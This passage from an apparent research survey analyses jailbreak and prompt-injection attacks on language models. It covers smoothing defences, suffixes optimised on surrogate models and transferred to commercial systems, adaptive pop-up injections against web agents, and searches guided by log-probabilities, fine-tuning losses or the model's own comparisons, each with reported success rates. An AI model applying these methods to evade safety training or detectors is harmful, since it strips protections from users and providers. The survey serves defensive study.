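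The threshold, τ = 0.000046, was already so low that an average equivalent to one fully flagged copy in about 22,000 is enough to raise an alarm. When the researchers raised it to 0.1 in the setting without padding, the average radii for both masking and random replacement fell to zero. They chose the low value by checking it on harmless prompts, but did not independently measure how often it would cause false alarms. They also used a million noisy copies per request to calculate the certificates, compared with the handful SmoothLLM uses to answer a message.

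More noise increases the radius but also destroys more of the request. If the noise masks everything after the fixed part, the radius becomes infinite, because neither a suffix nor anything else the user wrote after the first ten tokens can affect the decision.

For short requests, meaning also limits how large a useful certified radius can be. Chen and colleagues estimated by hand that an average of 2.12 tokens could be replaced before a request might stop being harmful, close to the certified radius of 2.02. When they repeated each request five times, this limit rose to 14.60, but the certified radius for Llama-3-8B with random replacement at 25% reached only 6.62, so the noise is the main constraint for long prompts.

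### Attacks that survive rewriting

Attacks that work through meaning don't depend on particular tokens surviving. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested SmoothLLM against such attacks on six models and found an average attack success rate of 13.33% without the defence and 15.17% with it. The rate stayed at 0% for three models, rose from 0% to 4% for DeepSeek and from 24% to 38% for Phi-4, and fell from 56% to 49% for Granite, a drop small enough to be chance. According to the paper, random characters almost never break this kind of attack, so SmoothLLM's vote reflects how each model would have responded anyway. The increase for Phi-4 resembles the weakened refusals that Jain and colleagues saw with retokenisation.

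Prompt injections can be equally insensitive to wording. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) studied AI agents that make purchases, using an attack written as a plain sentence and framed in sixteen ways. The attack succeeded in 80.6% of English trials and 81.1% of trials across ten languages. One model resisted the reworded versions, and the paper attributes this to how its developers had trained it to treat injected claims.

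An attacker can also optimise for several paraphrases at once, which is the textual equivalent of averaging over noise. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) tested this on assistants that search a collection of documents before answering. The attacker's document must match the user's query closely enough to rank among the top five results, and the defence paraphrases the query to spoil the match. Paraphrasing typically reduced the attack's retrieval success by less than 10%, and optimising the document for several versions of the query restored it on all eleven datasets. Because the defence paraphrased only the user's query, the result is weaker evidence about paraphrasing the malicious text itself.

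Some agents rewrite what they read before storing it in long-term memory. *MemPoison* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that malicious text can survive both this rewriting and a separate paraphrasing defence. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested several defences at Google DeepMind, including paraphrasing, and found that small changes to an attack could defeat many defences that had done well against a fixed set of attacks.

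*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) describes a smoothing defence that disrupts the prompt and then repairs it, and reports that the defence withstands adaptive attacks. The paper also analyses smoothing defences mathematically, which could help operators choose between them.

Hiding the paraphraser or the random changes from the attacker is most useful against attacks that depend on exact tokens. It helps much less when the attack is a clear instruction, because any faithful paraphraser will preserve the instruction. To remove it, the paraphraser would also have to detect attacks.

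## Attacks prepared on a substitute model

An attacker who can't see the target model's parameters can download an open model, called the surrogate, and use its parameters to optimise an attack. The attacker then sends the resulting text to the target. If it works there too, the attack has transferred. The optimisation runs on the attacker's own machines, so the target's operator can't slow it by limiting queries or feedback.

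### Searching on several models at once

A suffix optimised on one model may exploit a quirk of that model. To avoid this, Zou and colleagues looked for a single suffix that works on several surrogates and for many requests. For a suffix s, surrogates numbered m and requests xⱼ, the search minimises

ensemble loss(s) = Σₘ Σⱼ lossₘ(xⱼ + s)

where lossₘ is the usual loss for the wanted opening, measured on surrogate m. Suppose an attacker who wants a limerick has two surrogates and two candidate suffixes.

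| Suffix | Loss on surrogate 1 | Loss on surrogate 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| B | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.0 |

An attacker with only the first surrogate would choose A, which gives the wanted opening a probability of 82% on that model but 5% on the second. B gives it 41% and 33%, so B has the lower total loss (negative log probability) across the two models. B is also more likely to work on a third model, because it doesn't depend on a peculiarity of the first.

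GCG needs few changes to work with this loss. It limits the size of each gradient so that none dominates, then adds up the gradients from all the models and requests to make its shortlist. The gradients can be added directly only if the models divide text into the same tokens. GCG starts with one request and adds the next when the suffix works on all the requests so far.

One explanation of why such a suffix might work on an unseen model concerns how models represent harmful requests. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, used a model's refusal direction, which is the average internal state for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones. Adding this vector to the model's state tends to cause a refusal, and subtracting it tends to prevent one. If a(x) is the internal state after prompt x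 and r is the refusal direction, the suffix's push is

push(x, s) = a(x)·r − a(x + s)·r

Ball and colleagues generated 10,000 GCG suffixes on each of four models and found that suffixes with a large push, which make a request look less like something to refuse, transferred more often. Requests that only weakly activated the refusal direction were easier targets. How similar two requests were in meaning was a weak predictor of whether a suffix for one would work on the other. If different models learn to recognise harmful requests in similar ways, a suffix that weakens this recognition on several surrogates is likely to weaken it on the target too.

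Transfer can also work better in one direction than the other. Suffixes made on Llama-3.2-1B, which resisted attacks better, worked more often on Qwen-2.5-3B than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama. A resistant surrogate may therefore produce better suffixes, though fewer of them. *AnchorRep* (2026), which tests a defence with suffixes from 20 source models, reports that GCG succeeded on 77% of requests when run directly on a Mistral model and 5% on Llama-3-8B. It attributes the low rate to Llama's safety training. GCG's limits probably contributed, since random search had done far better on the closely related Llama-3.1-8B.

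### The rates of 2023

Zou and colleagues used 25 harmful requests to make two suffixes on two sizes of Vicuna and a third on Vicuna and Guanaco together. They joined these three to form a fourth, then tested the suffixes on the commercial models of the time with 388 other requests. The last column counts a request as a success if any of the four suffixes worked.

| Target | Request alone | Better Vicuna suffix | Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | Any of four |
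|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 2.6% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0% | 31.7% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

A longer search on the surrogates did not always improve transfer, though these results led many researchers to expect that suffixes would transfer almost anywhere. In one run, transfer improved for roughly the first half of the 500 steps and then declined, even as the loss on the surrogates kept falling. The suffix was apparently becoming specialised to the models used to make it.

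The rates also depend on what counts as success. In *LoFT*, Shah, Sharma and colleagues (2023) optimised suffixes on two Vicuna models and asked people to judge the replies. GPT-3.5 replied without refusing 48.7% of the time but gave relevant harmful content only 4.9% of the time, so a count of refusals can greatly overstate transfer. The earlier rates may still have been right, because OpenAI had changed the model in the meantime. With four surrogates instead of two, the rate of relevant harmful content was 20.8%, which supports using an ensemble.

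### Later doubts

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) repeated the 2023 procedure with the same combinations of surrogates and tested the suffixes on 13 open models. They judged the replies with Llama Guard, an open detector, and measured the gain from a suffix as the success rate with it minus the success rate without it. Transfer was inconsistent, and worst for models whose safety training used preference optimisation, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse replies. The average gain was zero for Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B and one version of Starling-7B.

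Using these models as surrogates didn't solve the problem. Suffixes made on Llama-2-7B failed on Llama-2-13B and vice versa, and suffixes made on the 13B model raised the attack success rate on that same model by only four percentage points on average. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They claim only that GCG seldom finds transferable suffixes for the resistant models, not that none exist. Their result depends on the search program as well as the models, and search programs have improved since.

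More recent commercial models have also resisted suffixes from small surrogates. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) optimised prompt injections with GCG on Qwen3-4B and tried the successful ones on seven other models. A shared model family evidently helped the injections transfer more than a similar size did. They succeeded 24% to 30% of the time on Qwen3-235B, which is from the same family but nearly sixty times as large, and less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a partial exception, at 7.7% for suffixes designed to work on many tasks and 1.9% for those made for a single task.

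### Training the surrogate to imitate the target

Vicuna's developers trained it on replies from ChatGPT, and Zou and colleagues suspected that this was why suffixes prepared on Vicuna worked so well on GPT-3.5. Attacks on image models often transfer well between a model and another trained to copy it. An attacker could exploit this by collecting the target's replies and training the substitute model on them.

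Copying the target's behaviour on every input would take a lot of data. Shah and colleagues reasoned that the surrogate only has to resemble the target on inputs close to the harmful requests, because that is where the search takes place. They trained Vicuna on a target's replies to requests similar to the harmful ones, leaving out refusals, and ran GCG on the trained surrogate. The table shows the share of attempts that human judges said produced relevant harmful content.

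| Source of the training replies | Success on Claude | Success on GPT-3.5 | Success on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.9% | 1.3% |
| Claude | 0% | 43.6% | 8.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 14.6% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4 | 0.5% | 3.4% | 1.0% |

For each of the three targets, the best surrogate was trained on another model's replies, which is not what we would expect if imitating the target explained the improvement. Imitating GPT-3.5 tripled the success rate on GPT-3.5, but imitating Claude raised it ninefold, and imitating GPT-4 didn't help against GPT-4. Shah and colleagues suggest that Claude produced better training data, with requests closer to the original harmful ones. Zou and colleagues had likewise found that suffixes made on Llama models trained on Claude's replies transferred better on average than those from their other surrogates.

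GPT-4 answered without refusing 89.7% of the time when given suffixes from the surrogate trained on its replies, but only about 1% of those answers were harmful. Most were about football, because the suffix contained that word.

A surrogate can copy a target's refusals without becoming as hard to attack. Meade and colleagues trained a surrogate, the base version of Llama-2-7B, on replies that included some from the target, the safety-trained version. With no suffix, the surrogate gave harmful replies to 0.2% of requests and the target to none. But GCG jailbroke the surrogate within a few steps and made slow progress on the target. A suffix that barely works on such a surrogate may therefore fail on the target.

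### A broader search

GCG refines a single suffix throughout its search and judges it by its average loss across requests. In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) identify a fault in each choice. The suffix with the lowest loss early in a run may not lead to the best one later. A request that already works still has some loss to reduce, so the search can keep lowering the loss on easy requests while hard ones continue to fail.

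Their method, BOSS, divides the usual 500 steps among several runs:

1. It runs GCG ten times for 30 steps each and keeps the ten final suffixes.
2. It sets aside suffixes that work on too few of the training requests, then ranks the rest by a combination of the average loss over all requests and the average over the hardest ones.
3. It continues the best four for 50 steps each.
4. It applies the same ranking to all fourteen suffixes and sends the winner to the target.

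All selection takes place on the surrogate, so the attacker never has to query the target during the search. Xiao and colleagues used Llama-2-7B as the surrogate, with 20 training requests, and tested the suffixes on 200 HarmBench requests.

| Model | Ordinary GCG | GCG with BOSS |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B (the surrogate) | 43.7% | 78.7% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 49.8% | 82.2% |
| Vicuna-7B | 73.8% | 75.0% |
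| Gemma-7B | 5.8% | 7.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 43.3% | 80.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 44.8% | 56.7% |
| Average of all seven targets | 52.5% | 69.7% |

The winning suffix has gone through at most 80 steps, which may also help to avoid the overspecialisation that Zou and colleagues saw in long runs. But success on the surrogate rose too, so this can't be the whole explanation. The main comparison doesn't include rates for requests without a suffix, so the gains from BOSS are more informative than the absolute figures. Gemma-7B was hard to attack, as it had been for Meade and colleagues, although a version of BOSS built on the improved I-GCG reached 26.8%.

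### Fifteen per cent after ten steps

At the other extreme, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) tested a very short search in *Risk Under Pressure*. They made suffixes on a surrogate with at most ten GCG steps of 128 trials each, about a two-hundredth of the standard number of trials, and sent them to Qwen3-8B, which stood in for a closed model. The attack succeeded on 15% of HarmBench requests and 6% of JailbreakBench requests.

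The paper's description of the models lists Tulu3-8B-DPO as the surrogate, but its results, tables and figures all list Qwen2.5-0.5B. Qwen2.5-0.5B is almost certainly correct, given how much computation the attack used. Dividing the success rate by the paper's figure for success per unit of computation gives roughly 31 trillion operations per request for the transfer attack, compared with 39 trillion for GCG on Qwen2.5-0.5B and 520 trillion for GCG on the Tulu model.

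The surrogate therefore belonged to an earlier generation of the target's family, which favours transfer. It was also very easy to attack, and GCG succeeded against it on 99% of HarmBench requests in ten steps or fewer. Tan and colleagues had reached a much lower rate on the same model with a longer search, but they used different requests and GPT-4o as the judge. The judge here was a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, which may have counted more responses as successes. The tables don't give Qwen3-8B's rate without a suffix, so some of the 15% may be requests that it would have answered anyway.

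The success rate on the target rose over the first few steps and then levelled off. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that the quality of the suffixes and the target's robustness limit this rate, and that more computation would not raise it. Ten steps are too few to establish this. Their general procedure also ends an attempt at its first success. If it did so on the surrogate, the search stopped improving most suffixes as soon as they worked on a very weak model. The 15% is better read as the result of a minimal search than as a limit on transfer.

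### When the target also has a defence

Jain and colleagues asked whether an attack adapted to a defence on a surrogate model would also get past that defence on the target model. What the attacker has to guess depends on which part of the system is hidden.

#### A hidden model behind a known defence

If the attacker can run a copy of the defence, only the attack's effect on the model has to transfer from the substitute to the target. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) measured this for agents that carry out tasks on websites. The attacker shows the agent an ordinary-looking pop-up, such as a notice that its session has expired, with a button that leads to a page the attacker controls. The attack succeeds if the agent then requests a file, types into a sign-in form or grants a permission before the defence intervenes.

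A language model rewrote each pop-up for up to ten rounds, using a description of the defence and feedback from a defended agent based on Qwen3-VL-8B, but without access to the agent's parameters or gradients. Zhang and colleagues then tested the pages that had worked in at least two of three runs, unchanged, on two other models behind the same defence. Averaged over the defences, the pages' success rate was between 84% and 95%, depending on the model and the type of agent.

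Most of the defences had barely affected even the unadapted pages, so getting past a defence is informative mainly where it had initially worked. In this benchmark, browser agents receive a screenshot and a list of page elements, while computer-use agents receive only a screenshot.

| Defence and agent | Unadapted page, Qwen | Adapted page, Qwen | Pages reused, of 180 | Reused on Gemma-4-12B | Reused on Muse-Glimmer-30B |
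|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard, browser | 15.9% | 80.6% | 149 | 91.3% | 96.6% |
| SnapGuard, computer-use | 24.3% | 78.3% | 140 | 95.2% | 81.9% |
| DeAction, computer-use | 60.9% | 88.3% | 157 | 94.9% | 94.7% |
| In-context examples, computer-use | 36.9% | 69.8% | 133 | 92.0% | 82.7% |

The last two columns cover only pages that had already succeeded against Qwen, which makes transfer look easier than it would be for a random page. But even if every page that failed against Qwen had also failed against Gemma, the SnapGuard pages for browser agents would still have succeeded against Gemma about 76% of the time.

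SnapGuard is a detector that examines the screenshot, which is much the same whichever model runs the agent, so a page that passes once should pass again. On Gemma, the reused pages succeeded exactly as often with SnapGuard as with no defence. The third defence in the table adds examples of cautious reasoning to the prompt of the agent's own model. It kept some of its effect, lowering attack success on Muse from 97.7% to 82.7%. Changing the agent's model therefore does little to help a separate detector, but it can matter when the defence depends on how the model responds.

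These attacks were also written in ordinary language, which may be why they transferred much better than GCG suffixes. The benchmark is evidence that hiding the model adds little protection against persuasive text. It doesn't settle whether hiding the model protects against token searches, the attacks Jain and colleagues had in mind.

#### A known model behind a hidden defence

In this case the attacker can test whether a text works on the model but has to guess what the defence will reject. Carlini and Wagner successfully attacked a defended image classifier by using a copy of it. Their result is the closest evidence on whether a substitute for the defence alone would work, but their copy replaced both the classifier and its defence.

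None of the transfer experiments on language models above measures how well an attack adapted to a surrogate defence performs against a different, hidden one. Zhang and colleagues always kept the same defence. Some of Chen and colleagues' unadapted suffixes got past a perplexity filter, which shows what an unaware attacker might achieve by luck, but they did not test what an attacker could do by preparing for a likely filter.

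Adaptation to one filter may partly carry over to another, since the suffixes that Boreiko and colleagues adapted to their word-pair filter also became more probable under a neural language model. An attacker could allow for differences between the surrogate filter and the real one by making the text more fluent than the surrogate requires. How much this would reduce the attack's success against the model is unknown.

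#### Both hidden

When the detector and the model are both hidden, the same text has to transfer to both. Suppose that 60% of an attacker's texts pass the hidden detector and 50% would work on the hidden model. If the two outcomes are independent, 30% of the texts do both. But if the two rates are only measured separately, the true share could be anywhere from 10% to 50%, depending on whether the texts that pass are the ones that work.

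Tests on commercial services come closest to this setting, but they don't isolate the defence. Zou and colleagues thought that Claude's chat interface had a content filter in front of the model, which may have lowered their success rate. Meade and colleagues gave little weight to their results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because they didn't know what filters or instructions surrounded the models, or whether OpenAI had already patched them against known suffixes. Neither study adapted its suffixes to a defence. The experiments therefore leave the hardest version of Jain and colleagues' question unanswered, because none of them tested an attack adapted to a surrogate defence against a target whose model and defence were both hidden. Real attackers may also combine a surrogate with queries to the target, which would let them correct wrong guesses.

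### Published detectors

Some developers publish their detectors' parameters, as Meta does with Llama Guard and OpenAI with GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B. If an operator relies on such a detector without changing it, the attacker has an exact copy of that part of the system. With D(x + s) as the detector's score for the full text and t as the level that triggers a rejection, the search becomes

minimise Σₘ lossₘ(x + s), subject to D(x + s) < t

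When the language model is secret but the detector is public, the attacker needs surrogates only for the loss. The attacker can test each candidate on the detector itself and discard those that fail the condition. Token search can be effective against such detectors, as the *Claudini* attack on GPT-OSS-Safeguard showed. This setting is therefore closer to the web-agent benchmark than to a system with both parts hidden.

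The copy may not be exact. An operator can keep the threshold secret, and GPT-OSS-Safeguard also follows a written policy that the operator supplies. An attacker can aim well below the likely threshold, but a different policy could change the verdict in ways that are harder to predict.

An operator can also train the public detector further and keep the new parameters private. Zhang and colleagues retrained the detector WARD on their attack pages, and the success of the unadapted pages fell from about 90% to zero. But false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for computer-use agents and 76.7% for browser agents. They report no new round of adaptation against the retrained detector, so it is still unknown how well it resists pages prepared on the public version or on a copy retrained the same way.

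## Attacks guided by scores that an interface returns

Many commercial interfaces return scores along with the text, usually so that developers can tell how confident the model was. An attacker who gets a score for every candidate suffix can search for an effective one directly on the target, instead of preparing it on a surrogate and guessing how the target will respond.

### Why a score can replace a gradient

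GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist candidates. It then compares their true losses, which requires no gradient. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues, 2024) exploits this fact in an attack that makes the shortlist another way and queries the target only for the losses.

Attacks lose little by working without gradients, because the gradient is a poor guide to which token swap is best. *PAL* (Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) tested an improved version of GCG on Llama-2-7B. After 1,000 steps, it made the model write the wanted opening word for word on 94% of requests. A version that chose its swaps at random reached 78%, and ordinary GCG, which uses gradients, reached 56%. Much of the improved version's lead over ordinary GCG came from a better choice of opening, so the gap between 94% and 78% better measures what gradients contribute.

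Random search only requires knowing whether a change lowered the loss, not the loss itself. The attacker can use any number that rises and falls with the loss, or a reliable statement of which suffix is better. If the cooking assistant begins with "Here" 2% of the time after one suffix and 3% after another, the attacker can keep the second without knowing either figure.

### What each kind of feedback supplies

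| Feedback | What the attacker learns | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of all tokens | the loss for any wanted reply, one token at a time | small random variation between queries |
| Log-probabilities of the likeliest tokens | the same, if the wanted token is on the list | only an upper bound if it isn't |
| Training loss | a number that roughly follows the loss | includes an unknown amount that depends on the input |
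| Detector's confidence | how close a text is to passing the detector | nothing about the language model |
| Comparison | which of two texts is better | no indication of how much better, and some answers are wrong |

*Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) describes what remains unknown when an interface lists only the most probable tokens. No hidden token can be more probable than the last one shown, and the probabilities of the hidden tokens add up to whatever the list leaves over. If an interface shows twenty tokens, the least likely at 0.2%, and "Here" is not among them, a suffix could raise the probability of "Here" a hundredfold, from 0.001% to 0.1%, without the attacker seeing any sign of it.

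*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) tracked a set of tokens associated with refusing and found only 2–3% of them in the list of the top twenty tokens, which made the list useless for the paper's purpose of monitoring a model's safety. An attacker, however, needs only one token to appear on the list. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) reports that wording the prompt to make this happen is often straightforward.

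Scores also vary when the input stays the same. Hayase and colleagues measured the loss of one text 1,000 times on GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct and found a standard deviation of 0.068. If noise of that size is normally distributed, an attacker would rank two suffixes correctly about 85% of the time when their true losses differ by 0.1, and almost always when they differ by 0.5. Hayase and colleagues did not correct for the noise because the losses of the best and worst suffixes in their program's pool usually differed by at least 3. Andriushchenko and colleagues saw similar variation on GPT-4 Turbo and report that it made their search less effective but did not stop it.

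Rounding can be a worse obstacle than noise. An attacker can average out noise by repeating a query, but if two suffixes always receive the same rounded score, repeating the queries will not distinguish them.

### Searches on log-probabilities

Hayase and colleagues tried to make GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct write exact strings. At each step, a surrogate model, Mistral 7B, scored 8,192 altered prompts, and only the best 32 went to the target. The attack succeeded on 86.0% of 574 strings, spending at most 20 cents on each. For 28% of the strings, the starting prompt, which repeated the string, was already enough. About 90% of the successful prompts worked again when the researchers retried them once.

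The surrogate could propose useful candidates even when suffixes made on it alone did not transfer. In a test on open models, suffixes made on the 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna never produced the target string on the 7-billion version. When the larger model proposed candidates and the smaller one supplied the losses, the attack succeeded on 38.8% of strings. An operator who relies on attacks failing to transfer is therefore exposed if the interface returns a usable score.

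The failures on GPT-3.5 were mostly strings longer than the 20-token prompt, which resembles the lack of freedom that Jain and colleagues described. The researchers retried 39 of these strings with a 40-token prompt and a budget of two dollars each, and all 39 attacks succeeded. The longer prompt also had room for a complete copy of the string, so the added freedom may not fully explain the improvement.

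Hayase and colleagues then attacked a detector without using a surrogate model. OpenAI's moderation service returned a score for each category of harmful content, and their program tried to reduce the sum of those scores. Using 20 strings and 2,000 requests, it found one 20-token suffix that got 99.2% of 554 other strings past the detector. About a third of all the strings had passed with no suffix. OpenAI did not publish the thresholds, but the attackers didn't need them, since they could keep lowering the scores until the detector no longer flagged the strings. They expected a perplexity filter to catch their suffixes, and did not test an attack adapted to evade one.

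Sitawarin and colleagues took gradients as well as losses from the surrogate. Their attack, PAL, could make up to 25,000 queries for each of 50 harmful requests, and two researchers judged the replies by hand. A simpler version dropped the surrogate and chose swaps at random. The table compares both with TAP, in which a language model rewrites the request using only the target's replies.

| Target | TAP, replies only | Scores, random swaps | Scores and surrogate |
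|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4% | 26% | 48% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, version 0613 | 80% | not tested | 84% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, version 1106 | 58% | not tested | 74% |

The last column shows the better of two versions of PAL, one of which also trained the surrogate on the target's replies. Two of the TAP figures, 4% and 80%, come from an earlier paper that defined success slightly differently. Even so, scores evidently mattered most on Llama-2-7B, the model that best resisted ordinary rewriting.

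In work first released in 2024, Andriushchenko and colleagues used neither gradients nor surrogate models. They combined a carefully written prompt with a 25-token suffix and used random search to raise the log-probability of one token at the start of the reply. GPT-4 graded the results on 50 requests, and an attack counted as successful only if the reply received the top grade.

| Target | Written prompt alone | With random search |
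|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 100% |

For all three, the search on harder requests started from a suffix that had worked on an easier one. Without this initialization, random search reached a success rate of only about 50% on Llama-2-7B.

The researchers also used the scores to write prompts by hand. They had developed their general prompt on GPT-3.5 by testing one rule at a time and checking the log-probability. That prompt failed completely on GPT-4o, and random search helped little, so they used log-probabilities again to write a new one. The 72% in the table is therefore also partly a result of score access, although it involved no automated search.

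### A loss from a customisation service

A fine-tuning interface can also return a score that is useful to an attacker. Several companies let customers train a private version of a model on their own examples, and report a training loss so that customers can see whether the training is working. Labunets and colleagues realised that the loss from Google's service for Gemini models could show how close an input came to producing a chosen reply, even though the ordinary Gemini interface returned no log-probabilities.

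Google had not published how it calculated this loss. By comparing it with figures from another Google service, Labunets and colleagues inferred roughly this relation:

training loss = loss for the chosen reply + K(input)

K depends on the input, which the attacker is changing, so it doesn't cancel out when the attacker compares two candidates, and some of the difference in their training loss has nothing to do with the reply. This matters less for long replies, whose own loss is large. In a test with short replies, the researchers added random tokens to a question and ranked ten versions at a time. The version with the lowest training loss was usually among the best few by log-probability, but often wasn't the best.

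Labunets and colleagues tested the attack on 40 prompt injections from Purple Llama, Meta's collection of security tests. The attack kept each injection's original instruction and optimised 20 tokens before it and 20 after. GPT-4o judged the replies under rules that they had tightened, because the original rules counted a reply as a success even when it warned the user about the injected instruction. As a control, they ran the same attack with random numbers in place of the losses.

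| Target | Original injection | Random numbers | Real training losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | 43.8% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 42.5% | 61.3% | 82.0% |

Nearly half of the improvement came without any information from the service. The reported rate for each injection is the best result from 45 rounds, so even a blind search had many chances to find helpful tokens by chance. Using the real losses added about 21 percentage points on each model.

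The returned scores made little difference when Labunets and colleagues reused injections made for Gemini 1.5 Flash on the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash. Of the injections made with the scores, 89.0% succeeded, compared with 85.5% of those made with random numbers instead. The researchers suggest that the newer model was better at following instructions, including injected ones.

The attack took about 15 hours per injection on Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 on Gemini 1.5 Flash. In April 2025, Google restricted the training settings so that customers could no longer match reported losses to individual inputs. OpenAI had tightened a similar setting around January, though Labunets and colleagues had not reported a problem to the company and don't know why it did so. They argue that such limits also hurt honest customers, who need control over training, and that removing the loss altogether would make the service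 much less useful. They report no attack on the restricted version, so it is unclear whether the change fully solved the problem.

### Withdrawing scores as a defence

A provider can defend its models against score-guided attacks by returning fewer scores, as OpenAI has done in stages. Around September 2023 it stopped reporting log-probabilities for text supplied by the user, which had been the easiest way to calculate the loss of a chosen reply. Hayase and colleagues reconstructed the loss from other features, at a higher cost. In March 2024 OpenAI changed one of those features, an option for making particular tokens more or less likely, so that it no longer affected the log-probabilities returned. Hayase and colleagues thought their attack was still possible but would be much more expensive, while Andriushchenko and colleagues considered it defeated.

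At about the same time, the list of returned log-probabilities grew from five tokens to twenty, as a developer noted in the OpenAI forum discussion *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?* Andriushchenko and colleagues needed only that list for their attacks on GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. Their results show that a small subset of log-probabilities can be enough to guide a search effectively, given a suitable prompt, although Labunets and colleagues write that it isn't.

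Providers restricted these features both to prevent jailbreaks and to protect model parameters. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* describes how outsiders could use the same features to recover the final layer of commercial models, and reports that Google and OpenAI changed their interfaces after learning of the attack. The restrictions may have protected parameters even where they failed to stop jailbreaks.

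OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, generally return no log-probabilities. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, another forum discussion, a developer who moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5-mini says they can no longer use them to measure how far to trust answers drawn from a collection of documents. Others had used them to estimate confidence in classifications. Some log-probabilities are still available when reasoning is switched off. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers who tested GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 got some, but several models returned server errors when asked for more than one alternative per token. This looks more like uneven support than a deliberate defence.

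Scores are still widely available elsewhere. According to the documentation surveyed in *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026), interfaces from OpenAI and Google and a hosted version of the Chinese model Kimi return up to twenty log-probabilities per token, and an interface for Alibaba's Qwen models returns up to five.

The best test of withholding scores entirely comes from Anthropic's Claude models, which returned no log-probabilities when Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked them. The researchers could not search for a suffix on Claude directly, so they optimised one on GPT-4 and tried it on Claude with their written prompt. This attack succeeded on 96% to 100% of requests with four versions of Claude and on none with two others, Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Opus. They also used a feature that let customers write the beginning of Claude's reply. This required no search and achieved 100% on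 every version, although the judge overcounted successes on Claude 2.1.

Sitawarin and colleagues anticipated something like this in 2024, arguing that removing log-probabilities would make an interface much less useful and would still not stop attacks, such as TAP, that work from replies. For interfaces that return no scores, they suggested calculating a score from the text of the reply, for example by having a language model grade it. An attacker can also ask the target model itself.

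### Asking the model to compare

In *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025; not the group that tested web agents) tried an attack in which the attacker sees only text and has no surrogate model. At each step, the attacker's program randomly changes part of the suffix and asks the target model, in a separate query, which version is more likely to produce the wanted result. If the model picks the new version, the program keeps it.

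The researchers first asked an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, to rate its confidence from 1 to 100 that an altered photograph showed a dog. Nearly all its answers were 0, 5 or 95, which is too coarse to reveal a small improvement. When they asked it to compare two versions instead, its choices agreed fairly well with its actual output scores. It wrongly preferred the new version only when the two scores were close. More often, it rejected a better version, which slows the search but doesn't misdirect it.

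The prompt injection tests consisted of 56 cases in which an assistant had a task such as summarising a document that contained a hidden instruction. An attack counted as successful if the assistant called the function the attacker wanted, such as one that sends an email.

| Target | Before the search | Guided by log-probabilities | Guided by comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 42.1% | 61.4% | 75.0% |
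| GPT-4o mini | 32.1% | 85.7% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 76.8% | 75.0% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 28.6% | unavailable | 55.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26.8% | unavailable | 62.5% |

On GPT-4o, the two searches succeeded in 43 and 42 of 56 cases. With so few cases, the margin of error on each rate is around 11 percentage points, so the experiment can show that comparisons weren't drastically worse, but not that the methods are equally good. The results for Claude are more important for defenders, because an attacker more than doubled the success rate on Sonnet 3.7 even though Anthropic had withheld the scores.

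Some of the rise from 26.8% to 62.5% may come from adding unusual tokens and trying repeatedly rather than from the comparisons. Zhang and colleagues did not run a control in which the program kept or discarded changes at random. On Gemini, such a control produced nearly half of the gain.

The jailbreak results raise the same doubt. Starting from the prompts of Andriushchenko and colleagues, with at most 200 queries per request, the search raised success from 28% to 98% on GPT-4.1 mini and from 0% to 100% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But it averaged only 4.9 queries on GPT-4.1 mini, too few for much guidance to accumulate. And Andriushchenko and colleagues had already reached 96% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a suffix from GPT-4 and no comparisons. On Claude Sonnet 4, the search reached only 40%, after an average of 79 queries.

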